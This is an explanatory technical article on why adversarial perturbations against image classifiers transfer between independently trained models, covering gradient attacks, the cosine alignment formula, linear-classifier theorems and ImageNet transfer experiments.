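# Why adversarial attacks transfer between independently trained models

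## What it means for an attack to transfer

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, most often a picture, that someone has changed very slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer, although a person still sees the same thing. The change is called an adversarial perturbation. An attack transfers when a perturbation made on one model (the source model) also makes a separately trained model (the target model) give a wrong answer. Attackers usually find a perturbation by working on a single model, and it often transfers to others.

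In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured transfer between two copies of Inception v3, a neural network that classifies photographs. Both copies were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, but they started from different random numbers and saw the photographs in a different order. Using only the first copy to work out the changes, the researchers altered 1,000 test photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Of the altered photographs that fooled the first copy, 56% also fooled the second. With the copies' roles reversed, the figure was 58%.

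In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained a small network on each, so the networks shared no training images. They then looked for the smallest perturbations that fooled the first network on every test image. These fooled the second network only 5.9% of the time, not far above its 2.4% error rate under random noise of about the same size. But when they enlarged the same perturbations from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1 (with black at 0 and white at 1), the second network got 43% of the images wrong, against 2.7% under equally large noise. The original perturbations had mostly pointed in a direction that could fool the second network, but they were too small.

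Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that attacks also transfer between models other than neural networks. They trained five models of each kind on five separate sets of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of perturbations transferred between logistic regression models, which add up the pixel values with learned weights, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. Perturbations made on a logistic regression model also fooled a decision tree, which has no weights, on 87% of images. Neural networks were the hardest to fool with perturbations made on other kinds of model, with error rates from 0.82% to 38%. These perturbations were several times larger than those of Szegedy and colleagues, so the two papers' percentages are not directly comparable.

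### Budgets, norms and rates

An attack with no size limit can always succeed, since it can replace the picture with a different one. Experimenters therefore set a budget, the largest perturbation allowed, in a stated norm (a rule for measuring the length of a list of numbers). The $L_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest change to any single number. The 16 brightness steps above are an $L_\infty$ budget.

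In a large image, a perturbation can be small in $L_\infty$ norm but large in $L_2$ norm. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. Changing every value by one brightness step gives a perturbation of $L_\infty$ size 1, which nobody would notice, and $L_2$ size 388. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this difference as the basis of its explanation for why adversarial examples exist. If a model's score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, then moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when the change to each input is tiny.

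An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that when the methods of the time were applied to one source model, the untargeted perturbations transferred easily, but the targeted ones almost never made another model give the chosen label.

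The transfer rate is the share of perturbations successful on the source model that also succeed on the target model. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls it the "fooling rate" and describes it as the most popular measure. It is written $Q/P$, where $P$ perturbations fool the source and $Q$ of those also fool the target. The choice of denominator matters. In one experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, 13% of the perturbations that worked on the first Inception network also worked on the second. When they instead counted the second network's errors on all 1,000 altered photographs, the figure was 32%. Part of the difference is ordinary error, because a network of this kind misclassifies about 22% of unaltered photographs. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only photographs that all their models classified correctly before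 alteration.

### Gradient attacks

Training changes a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list with one entry for each input number, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. Viewed as an arrow in the space of possible inputs, the gradient points in the model's sensitive direction, the one in which a small step raises the loss fastest, and the arrow's length is the rate at which the loss rises in that direction.

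A one-step attack computes the gradient $g$ once and uses the whole budget in a single step. Judging by the gradient alone, the best step under an $L_2$ budget $e$ is $e\,g/\lVert g\rVert$. Under an $L_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$ it is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which moves every input by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its entry in $g$. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the $L_\infty$ version as the fast gradient sign method, which produced the 56% and 58% above.

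Projected gradient descent, despite its name, increases the loss by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient after each. Whenever a step would leave the budget, the procedure moves the input back to the nearest allowed point (*The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, 2023). Under an $L_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each number to its permitted range. Kurakin and colleagues used a version that moved each value by one brightness step at a time, for 20 rounds. It did more damage to the source network than the one-step attack but transferred less well, at 46% and 41%. They suggested that the many-step attack overfits to the source network's parameters, but they did not test this. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), however, many-step perturbations made on another network did more harm to an ordinarily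 trained network than one-step perturbations made on that network itself.

### The first-order formula

Write $g_s$ for the gradient of the source model's loss at some input $x$, and $g_t$ for the gradient of the target model's loss at the same input. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the target's loss $\ell_t$ changes approximately in a straight line:

$$\ell_t(x+\delta) \approx \ell_t(x) + \delta\cdot g_t .$$

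The attacker does not know $g_t$ and steps along the source gradient instead, so $\delta = e\,g_s/\lVert g_s\rVert$. Putting this in gives

$$\text{rise in the target's loss} \;\approx\; e\,\frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert} \;=\; e\,\lVert g_t\rVert\cos(g_s,g_t).$$

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the formula in this form in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. It multiplies the length of the step, the steepness of the target's loss, and the cosine of the angle between the two models' sensitive directions. This cosine is called the direction alignment of the two models, which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions, where the attack makes the target model more accurate).

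An attacker with full access to the target could step along $g_t$ and raise the target's loss by $e\lVert g_t\rVert$, the largest first-order increase possible for a step of that size. The cosine is therefore the fraction of this maximum that a step along $g_s$ achieves. A related measure, the transfer ratio, divides the increase in the target's loss by the increase that the same step causes in the source's loss. It equals the cosine times $\lVert g_t\rVert/\lVert g_s\rVert$, so the two measures match when the gradients are equally long.

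Attacks often transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction. The cosine between the two models' gradients alone cannot explain this, because it is the same in both directions. In *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) attribute the difference to gradient length, because at a given angle an attack does more damage to the model with the steeper loss.

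Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the step is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_s)$. The target's loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $g_t$, with each entry subtracted instead of added where the two gradients disagree in sign. Sign agreement therefore matters most for the inputs that most affect the target's loss.

A perturbation can raise the target's loss without changing its answer. The target errs only when the correct class loses its lead over the runner-up, and that lead varies from image to image. Suppose that two models have equal leads on an image and equally steep gradients, and that both respond exactly linearly. A perturbation just long enough to fool the source must then grow by a factor of $1/\cos$ to fool the target, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With a cosine of 0.1, it must be ten times as long. In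 their digit experiment, Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations by a factor of about 1.6, and 43% then succeeded. By this rough calculation, those 43% would need cosines of 0.6 or more. Real networks are not linear and their leads differ, so this estimate shows little more than that the two networks were far from unrelated.

The estimate breaks down when the loss surface curves within the length of the step. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac12 e^2\,u\cdot H_t u$, where $u$ is the direction of the step and $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the target's loss. This term grows with the square of the step length, so it eventually exceeds the first-order change. This happens at shorter steps when the cosine is small, because the first-order change is then small too. The formula is therefore least reliable for pairs of models whose gradients are nearly at right angles.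 Demontis and colleagues expect it to hold for sufficiently small perturbations, and for larger ones if the model is linear or only slightly curved.

The evidence is mixed on how curved actual networks are over the distances that matter. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit image along the gradient-sign direction of a network and found that the class scores changed in long linear stretches. On ImageNet, however, Kurakin and colleagues found that the one-step attack made the source network misclassify 63% to 69% of photographs at every budget from 2 to 32. If the loss kept rising linearly, a budget sixteen times larger should have caused many more errors. The cosine at the starting point is thus a good guide to the effect of a short step, but a weaker guide to transfer rates at the budgets most experiments use.

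### Almost orthogonal, compared with what?

Two sensitive directions with a cosine of 0.05 are 87 degrees apart, but they may still be related, depending on the number of dimensions.

Suppose one direction is fixed and another is drawn at random, with every direction equally likely. If we choose coordinates so that the fixed direction lies along the first axis, the cosine between the two is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages zero, its variance is $1/d$, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt d$. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the same variance, along with the exact distribution.

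| Input | Dimensions | Typical cosine of two random directions | A cosine of 0.05 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.018 | 2.8 times chance |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 19 times chance |

In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly orthogonal, so a measured cosine should be compared with $1/\sqrt d$ rather than with 1. This matters because Liu and colleagues report that the gradients of different ImageNet models are orthogonal, even though perturbations transfer between the models. A cosine of 0.05 is small beside 1 but can be many times what chance would produce, though it still gives an attacker only a twentieth of the possible first-order damage.

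A cosine of 0.02 between two models' gradients on a single 32 by 32 image could easily be due to chance. An average of 0.02 over a thousand images would be strong evidence that the gradients are related, because chance values are as often negative as positive and largely cancel. The $1/\sqrt d$ baseline applies only if all directions are equally likely. If both models' gradients lay within the same 100 dimensions and were otherwise unrelated, their typical cosine would be 0.1. A value above $1/\sqrt d$ may therefore mean only that both models are sensitive to the same broad family of patterns, though that is also a similarity between them.

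### Changing the input or changing the inside

So far the perturbation has been a change to the picture. One can also reach into the network and change the numbers that it computes on the way to an answer. These numbers, the activations of a layer, form the model's internal representation of the input. In the simplest case a last step, the readout, multiplies the representation by a fixed list of weights to produce a score. The two kinds of attack differ in where the perturbation enters:

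```
Input space:
  (image + perturbation) -> layers -> representation -> readout -> score

Representation space:
  image -> layers -> (representation + perturbation) -> readout -> score
```

Gupta and colleagues, who call input-space attacks "data-space" attacks, write the model as $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the layers before the readout $w$. An input-space attack changes the output to $w\cdot\phi(x+\delta)$, while a representation-space attack changes it to $w\cdot(\phi(x)+\delta)$, a difference of exactly $w\cdot\delta$ from the original score. For a representation-space attack, the sensitive direction is therefore $w$ itself, and the formula above is exact, with the harm to the target model depending on the cosine between the two models' readouts.

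Adding a vector to an image is mathematically almost the same as adding one to a layer's activations, but only the pixel coordinates are sure to match across models. Every image model of a given input size receives the same pixels in the same order, so a change to the top left pixel is the same change for all of them. The same vector can be added to the activations of two networks only if the layers are the same size, and even then the seventeenth number in one need not correspond to the seventeenth in the other. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that individual coordinates seem to matter little. They found that the images that most strongly activated a random combination of units were just as alike as those that most strongly activated a single unit.

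To explain transfer, we therefore need to know why the sensitive directions of independently trained models agree more than they would by chance, and when they don't.

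## Two linear classifiers trained on separate samples

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a learned weight, adds the results and classifies the input by the sign of the total. Its sensitive direction is the weight vector, up to sign, at every input, so the first-order formula is exact for its score. Whether an attack transfers between two linear classifiers therefore depends mainly on the angle between their weight vectors.

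### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, to show how small changes to many pixels add up along a weight vector. The model's error rate was 1.6%. They then moved every pixel by 0.25 (on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white), up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the error rate rose to 99%. People can't see how the added pattern relates to the difference between a 3 and a 7. Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because its contributions to the weighted sum mostly cancel.

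Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a perturbation harms a model if it has a positive dot product with the gradient of the model's loss and is long enough. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions of the input space, and a perturbation made on one model has a fair chance of working on another. To explain why different models often give the same wrong answer, they proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same training data. Because learning algorithms generalise, different subsets of the data should produce roughly the same weights, and therefore the same weaknesses.

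To test this, they made perturbations on a deep network and tried them on two shallow models, a linear one and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored centre. When both the deep network and the linear model were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. The hypothesis predicts this difference, but the RBF network also agreed with the linear model 53.6% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that it behaves partly linearly too. They accepted that their hypothesis does not explain all the shared mistakes.

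Their results for an ensemble of twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds are stronger evidence that attacks transfer, but do not show why. Perturbations designed against one network made the ensemble misclassify 87.9% of digits, compared with 91.1% for perturbations designed against all twelve. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites later work that found the explanation does not hold for models trained on ImageNet, which has larger images.

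### A worked example

The following example uses invented data to illustrate how similar we should expect the weights of two separately trained models to be. Its numbers come from arithmetic rather than an experiment.

Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. It equals $y\mu+z$, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector (the signal) and $z$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. Two people each collect $n$ labelled samples of their own, and each builds a classifier by averaging the samples, with the sign of the $-1$ samples reversed:

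$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i=\mu+\text{sampling noise}.$$

The sampling noise has variance $1/n$ in each coordinate, so its squared length is about $d/n$. In many dimensions it is nearly orthogonal to $\mu$, which makes the squared length of $w$ about $\lVert\mu\rVert^2+d/n$. The two classifiers' sampling noises are independent and so nearly orthogonal to each other, and only the signal contributes to the dot product of the two weight vectors. The cosine between them is therefore

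$$\cos(w_s,w_t)\approx\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+d/n}.$$

For example, a 32 by 32 colour image has $d=3{,}072$ coordinates. If the signal has length 3 and is equally strong in every coordinate, it shifts each one by 0.054, against noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a single coordinate predicts the label 52% of the time. With 341 training samples each, the two classifiers combine all the coordinates and are right about 98% of the time. The cosine between them is about 0.5, or 28 times the typical magnitude for two random directions.

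A typical point lies 2.1 from both the source model's boundary and the target's. Moving the point straight towards the source's boundary brings it closer to the target's only half as fast, so it crosses the source's boundary after a step of 2.1 and the target's after a step of 4.2. The longer step is under 8% of the length of the input and changes each coordinate by about 0.08, which is small compared with the noise. A random step of that length would typically move the point only 0.08 towards or away from the target's boundary.

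The points' distances from the boundaries have a standard deviation of 1, so the error rates rise gradually as the step grows. At a step of 2.1, the source model misclassifies half of the points and the target model about 14%. At 4.2, they misclassify 98% and 50%.

Fewer samples mean more sampling noise and a smaller cosine. The last column of the table shows the case with a stronger signal but very few samples.

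| | Signal 3, 341 samples | Signal 3, 38 samples | Signal 6, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each classifier | 98% | 83% | 97% |
| Cosine between them | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Step to cross the source's boundary | 2.1 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Step to cross the target's boundary | 4.2 | 9.5 | 18.5 |
| The latter as a share of the input's length | 8% | 17% | 33% |

The two models' weight vectors align more closely when the shared signal is large relative to the sampling noise. An attack computed on one model can make up for imperfect alignment with the other by taking a step longer by a factor of $1/\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the weight vectors. Accuracy alone does not determine this alignment. With a signal of 6 and ten samples, each classifier is right 97% of the time, although noise accounts for about nine tenths of the squared length of its weight vector.

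The two people in the example shared no data. If they shared a fraction $s$ of their samples, their weight vectors would also share some sampling noise, and the numerator of the cosine would become $\lVert\mu\rVert^2+s\,d/n$. With 38 samples each, half of them shared, the cosine would rise from 0.10 to 0.55. Models trained on the same data can thus share sampling noise as well as signal. This may partly explain why attacks transferred so well between the two copies of Inception, which were trained on the same photographs.

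Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove the rule behind the $1/\cos$ factor for any two linear classifiers, whatever the data. They are interested in defence, because many different models often fit a dataset almost equally well (a "Rashomon set"), and an organisation whose model is under attack could switch to another at a wide angle to it. Shifting the boundary parallel to itself would probably not help, because the angle would stay the same. They also attacked small decision trees, which have no weight vectors, so they measured difference by how often two trees disagreed on ordinary data. The trees that disagreed most with the attacked tree kept the highest accuracy on the perturbed data.

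Unlike attacks on image classifiers, the attack in the worked example removes the evidence of the true class. A step of 4.2 is as long as the source's weight vector, so the attacker in effect subtracts that vector from a typical point of class $+1$. This removes all of $\mu$ and adds sampling noise that hardly affects the target. Even a classifier that used $\mu$ exactly could then only guess. When an attack transfers between image classifiers, a person can still see what the picture shows, so the models must share something that people do not rely on, perhaps the predictive but easily reversed patterns called non-robust features. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) makes the same distinction for linear classifiers and separately studies attacks that leave the true label unchanged.

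The direction $\mu$, which points along the difference between the class means, is better for fooling both models than the source's weight vector. A step of length 3 along $\mu$ would take a typical point across both boundaries, whether the classifiers were trained on 341 samples or 38.

### Guarantees for models that fit the same data

The example relies on Gaussian data and a particular training rule. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) prove results that need neither. They call a direction adversarial for a classifier at a point if the classifier labels the point correctly and some step in that direction changes its prediction. This condition is much weaker than success within a perturbation budget, because the step can be any length.

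Charles and colleagues first consider all the linear classifiers that label every point of a training set correctly. One of these, with weight vector $w^*$, has the largest margin, meaning that its boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point. They prove that, at every training point, the direction along $w^*$ towards the opposite class is adversarial for all of these classifiers.

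The proof is short. By a standard result about maximum-margin classifiers, $w^*=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i x_i$, where no $\alpha_i$ is negative and $\sum_i\alpha_i y_i=0$. Any other classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$ that labels the training set correctly satisfies $y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)>0$ at every point, so

$$w\cdot w^*=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)>-b\sum_i\alpha_i y_i=0.$$

The two weight vectors are therefore less than 90 degrees apart, and a long enough step along $w^*$ must cross the other classifier's boundary.

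The theorem guarantees that a shared direction exists, but an attacker who works only on the source model steps along that model's weights instead of $w^*$. Charles and colleagues draw two classifiers that separate the same points, but where a step along the first one's weights never crosses the second one's boundary. This can't happen if both classifiers have large margins. The same proof, with the margins kept in, shows that the cosine between $w$ and $w^*$ is at least the margin of $w$ divided by the largest possible margin. If both classifiers have more than 71% of the largest margin, each one's weights are within 45 degrees of $w^*$. The two weight vectors are then less than 90 degrees apart, so an attack on either classifier will transfer at some step length.

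Charles and colleagues prove that any step along $w^*$ longer than the largest possible margin makes each classifier misclassify at least one training point. They also say that a single step length works for every classifier and every point, but this does not follow from their proof. A classifier whose weight vector is nearly perpendicular to $w^*$ may need an arbitrarily long step at points far from its boundary.

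A second theorem covers two classifiers trained on separate samples of $n$ points from the same distribution. It makes three assumptions about the outcome of training:

- no weight vector is longer than some bound $B$;
- the two training runs are independent;
- each classifier gives the correct class a score of at least 1 on all but a fraction $\rho$ of its own training points.

Inputs have length at most $R$. Then, with probability at least $1-4/n^2$, there is one vector that gives an adversarial direction for both classifiers on at least

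$$(1-2\rho)n-2BR\sqrt n-4\sqrt{n\ln n}$$

points of each sample. The reasoning is that a classifier that does well on its own sample will probably do well on the other one too. Both classifiers therefore label most of the combined data correctly, and the first theorem applies to those points.

For large $n$ and small $\rho$, this covers most of the data, but the bound is loose. In the worked example with 341 samples, taking $R$ to be the typical input length, the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing, even though the cosine is 0.5. Each classifier would need several thousand samples for the bound to be positive.

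With more than two classes, Charles and colleagues find a shared direction that moves points out of a given class. They cannot guarantee which class the points will move to, because the same step may also raise the score of a third class. This fits the finding that untargeted attacks transfer much more easily than targeted ones.

### From linear models to small networks

Charles and colleagues extend the result to some neural networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then adds up the units' outputs, weighted by a second set of weights, and outputs $+1$ if the total is above a threshold. The theorem requires the second set of weights to be nonnegative.

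Under that condition, the inputs that the network labels $-1$ form a convex region, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. Let $v$ be the vector from a training point labelled $-1$ to one labelled $+1$. If the network labels both points correctly, following $v$ from the first point leads out of the region. A direction that leads out of a closed convex region from one point also does so from every other point, if followed far enough. So $v$ is adversarial for every such network that labels the two points correctly, at every class $-1$ input that the network classifies correctly. The argument does not cover class $+1$, whose region need not be convex, or ordinary networks, whose weights have both signs.

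A linear classifier divides the space into two half-spaces, which are both convex, so $v$ also works against linear classifiers that label the training data correctly. The reverse can fail. Charles and colleagues use two points labelled $+1$, at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and one labelled $-1$, at $(0,-1)$. The maximum-margin classifier separates them with a horizontal line, so $w^*$ points straight up. The network printed in their appendix does not classify the three points correctly, but changing a few signs gives one that does. It answers $-1$ exactly when

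$$|x_1|\le\tfrac12+\tfrac14x_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the horizontal and vertical coordinates. This region is a wedge that widens upwards. Moving the point $(0,-1)$ straight up keeps it inside the wedge forever, although it soon crosses the linear classifier's boundary. A step along $v=(1,2)$, towards one of the $+1$ points, crosses both boundaries at $(0.5,0)$.

This gives a second reason, besides unequal gradient lengths, why attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. To look for the same asymmetry in practice, Charles and colleagues trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines (maximum-margin classifiers that tolerate some errors), each on 10,000 randomly chosen MNIST digits. Many-step attacks transferred between models of the same kind, and attacks made on the networks fooled the linear models much more often than random noise did. Attacks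 made on the linear models fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise did. The result agrees with the theory, but the experiment used ordinary gradient attacks rather than the directions constructed in the proofs, and the networks did not have to meet the condition on weights.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) reaches a broader result by treating attack and defence as a game between parties with limited compute. Loosely stated, the result is that every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence against adversarial inputs. Unlike the theorems about linear classifiers, it does not identify a shared direction.

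### Errors near every point

Another line of theory explains adversarial examples by the concentration of measure, which means that volume in high-dimensional spaces tends to lie close to the boundary of any large region. On a sphere with thousands of dimensions, for example, almost every point is very close to the equator, wherever the poles are.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a search along the inner sphere found errors an average of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

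They then proved an upper limit, for any classifier of this data, on the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error. For a given error rate, this distance is largest when all the errors lie in a single round cap of the sphere. In $n$ dimensions it is then about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt n$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. The networks they trained ranged from one with a single hidden layer to one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and all came close to the limit.

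Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove similar results for other data on the sphere and for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. On the sphere, consider a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the surface. A random point of that class is either already misclassified or within $\varepsilon$ of an error with probability at least

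$$1-V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Here $V$ measures how concentrated the class is, with $V=1$ if it is spread evenly over the sphere. For evenly spread data in 3,072 dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, fewer than one point in a million is safe. But if the class occupies a tiny part of the sphere, $V$ can be large enough to make the bound useless. Shafahi and colleagues therefore conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than the number of dimensions, is the main cause of adversarial examples.

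Real images are far from evenly spread. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues built a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than its error rate required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry and says they probably do not explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

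These limits also hold for error regions of any shape, so they cannot explain why two models' errors should lie in the same direction. For example, one classifier on the 500-dimensional sphere might be wrong wherever the first coordinate exceeds 0.104, and another wherever the second coordinate does. Each is wrong on about 1% of points, and a typical point is about 0.1 from the errors of both. But the shortest step into the first classifier's errors barely changes the second coordinate, so the second classifier is still wrong on only about 1% of the perturbed points.

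## Image classifiers whose gradients are almost orthogonal

When the weight vectors of two linear classifiers have a cosine of 0.1, an attack on one needs a step ten times as long to fool the other. The gradients of large image classifiers are even closer to orthogonal, yet untargeted attacks transfer between them easily. Liu and colleagues observed both in five networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 share a design but differ in depth, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each have a different design.

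The researchers picked 100 photographs at random from those that all five networks classified correctly. For each photograph, they computed the cosine between the gradients of every pair of networks. The average cosines for the ten pairs ranged from 0.01 to 0.04.

They measured the size of a perturbation by its root-mean-square change, the square root of the average squared change to a pixel value, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this is the $L_2$ length divided by 388. Most of their perturbations had a size of about 23, which is large compared with the Inception experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, where no pixel value changed by more than 16.

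The table shows the percentage of photographs that the target network still classified correctly after a one-step attack along the source network's gradient. A low percentage means that the attack transferred well. The average cosines are in brackets, and the last row is for random noise of the same size.

| Perturbation made on | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
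| ResNet-152 | 4% | 13% (0.04) | 13% (0.03) | 20% (0.02) | 12% (0.01) |
| ResNet-101 | 19% (0.04) | 4% | 11% (0.03) | 23% (0.02) | 13% (0.01) |
| ResNet-50 | 25% (0.03) | 19% (0.03) | 5% | 25% (0.02) | 14% (0.01) |
| VGG-16 | 20% (0.02) | 16% (0.02) | 15% (0.02) | 1% | 7% (0.02) |
| GoogLeNet | 25% (0.01) | 25% (0.01) | 17% (0.01) | 19% (0.02) | 1% |
| Random noise | 83% | 86% | 78% | 74% | 67% |

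The attacks made the other networks misclassify 75% to 93% of the photographs, compared with 14% to 33% for noise. A many-step attack of similar size fooled its source network on every photograph and made the other networks misclassify 61% to 95%.

For the targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues gave each photograph a wrong label very different in meaning from the true one. The many-step attack made the source network give that label every time, but no other network gave it on more than 4% of photographs. Enlarging the perturbations to a size of about 31 did not help. The one-step attack rarely produced the chosen label even on its own source network. To see why, the researchers took one photograph and mapped the labels each network gave on a plane through it, spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. Each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the whole plane,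 and a one-step attack searches only a single line.

When an untargeted attack on VGG-16 fooled two networks, they still gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, depending on the pair, even though 999 wrong labels were possible.

### Is the step long enough to make up for the angle?

The cosines are small but well above chance. Gupta and colleagues give the average absolute cosine of two random directions as $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is about 0.002 in 150,528 dimensions. The measured averages are 5 to 19 times larger, and all ten are positive.

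By the first-order formula, a step of size $e$ along the source's gradient has the same effect on the target as a step of size $e\cos\theta$ along the target's own gradient, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Liu and colleagues found that attacks of size below 2 fooled the network they were made on. A step of 23.5 is about twelve times as long, so a cosine of 1/12, or about 0.08, should be enough for transfer. These small attacks averaged 1.21 to 1.55, depending on the network, which lowers the required cosine to between 0.05 and 0.07.

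All ten measured cosines are lower than this. With a cosine of 0.02, a step of 23.5 has the same first-order effect as a direct step of 0.47, which is about a third of the size of the direct attacks. Across the pairs, the first-order effect covers between a fifth and three quarters of the required distance. If the networks responded linearly and the small attacks were as small as possible, most of the one-step attacks would have failed.

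The small attacks were probably larger than necessary, because Liu and colleagues did not penalize size. If the boundaries were only a fifth as far away, a cosine of about 0.01 would be enough and the linear formula could account for every pair. The figures are also averages, and some photographs must have had higher cosines or closer boundaries. The figures therefore do not prove that curvature is needed to explain the transfer.

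Other results show that the networks are far from linear over a distance of 23. Random noise of this size typically has a cosine of only 0.0026 with any gradient, so its first-order effect should be almost zero, equal to that of a step of 0.06 directly along the gradient. It still caused errors on 14% to 33% of photographs. The one-step attack also failed against its own source network on 1% to 5% of photographs, although the step was at least 15 times the size of the small attacks. When Liu and colleagues moved one photograph along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's answer switched between right and wrong several times, whereas a linear classifier can switch only once along a straight line.

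On the plane Liu and colleagues mapped, moving backwards along VGG-16's gradient also led out of the correct region sooner than moving in the random direction. To first order, a backward step should make VGG-16 more confident of the right answer. They attributed this to the gradient changing direction at larger distances. If VGG-16's loss curved upwards along that line, it would rise in both directions. If the other networks' losses did the same, VGG-16's gradient could be a harmful direction for them too, even at a right angle to their own gradients. This is only a possibility, since the plot covers a single photograph and they did not measure the curvature.

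The cosine also poorly predicts which pairs transfer best. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have the highest cosine, 0.04, and attacks between them left 13% and 19% of photographs correctly classified. Attacks from the three ResNets on GoogLeNet, where the cosine is 0.01, left 12% to 14% correctly classified. Noise harmed GoogLeNet more than the other networks, so it may simply be easier to fool.

On the same plane, the boundaries of the correct region nearly coincided for all five networks. VGG-16 also had a small hole inside that region, where it alone gave a wrong answer. A small attack on VGG-16 can end up in such a hole and fail to transfer, while a large one passes beyond the boundary that all the networks share. This fits the finding that the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of photographs correctly under small attacks. But even small attacks fooled the other networks about 8%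 of the time on average, compared with at most 3% for noise four times as large.

### Combining gradients

A single direction can fool two models even if their gradients are exactly orthogonal. If the gradients are equally long, the direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a step 1.41 times as long as a direct attack would fool both. An attacker who has only the source model cannot find this direction, but an attacker with several source models can look for directions that fool them all.

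Liu and colleagues attacked four of their five networks at once and tested the result on the fifth. Untargeted many-step perturbations with a size of only about 17 left the fifth network correct on at most 6% of photographs. Targeted perturbations with a size of about 30 made it give the chosen label on 11% to 46% of photographs, compared with at most 4% when the attack used a single network.

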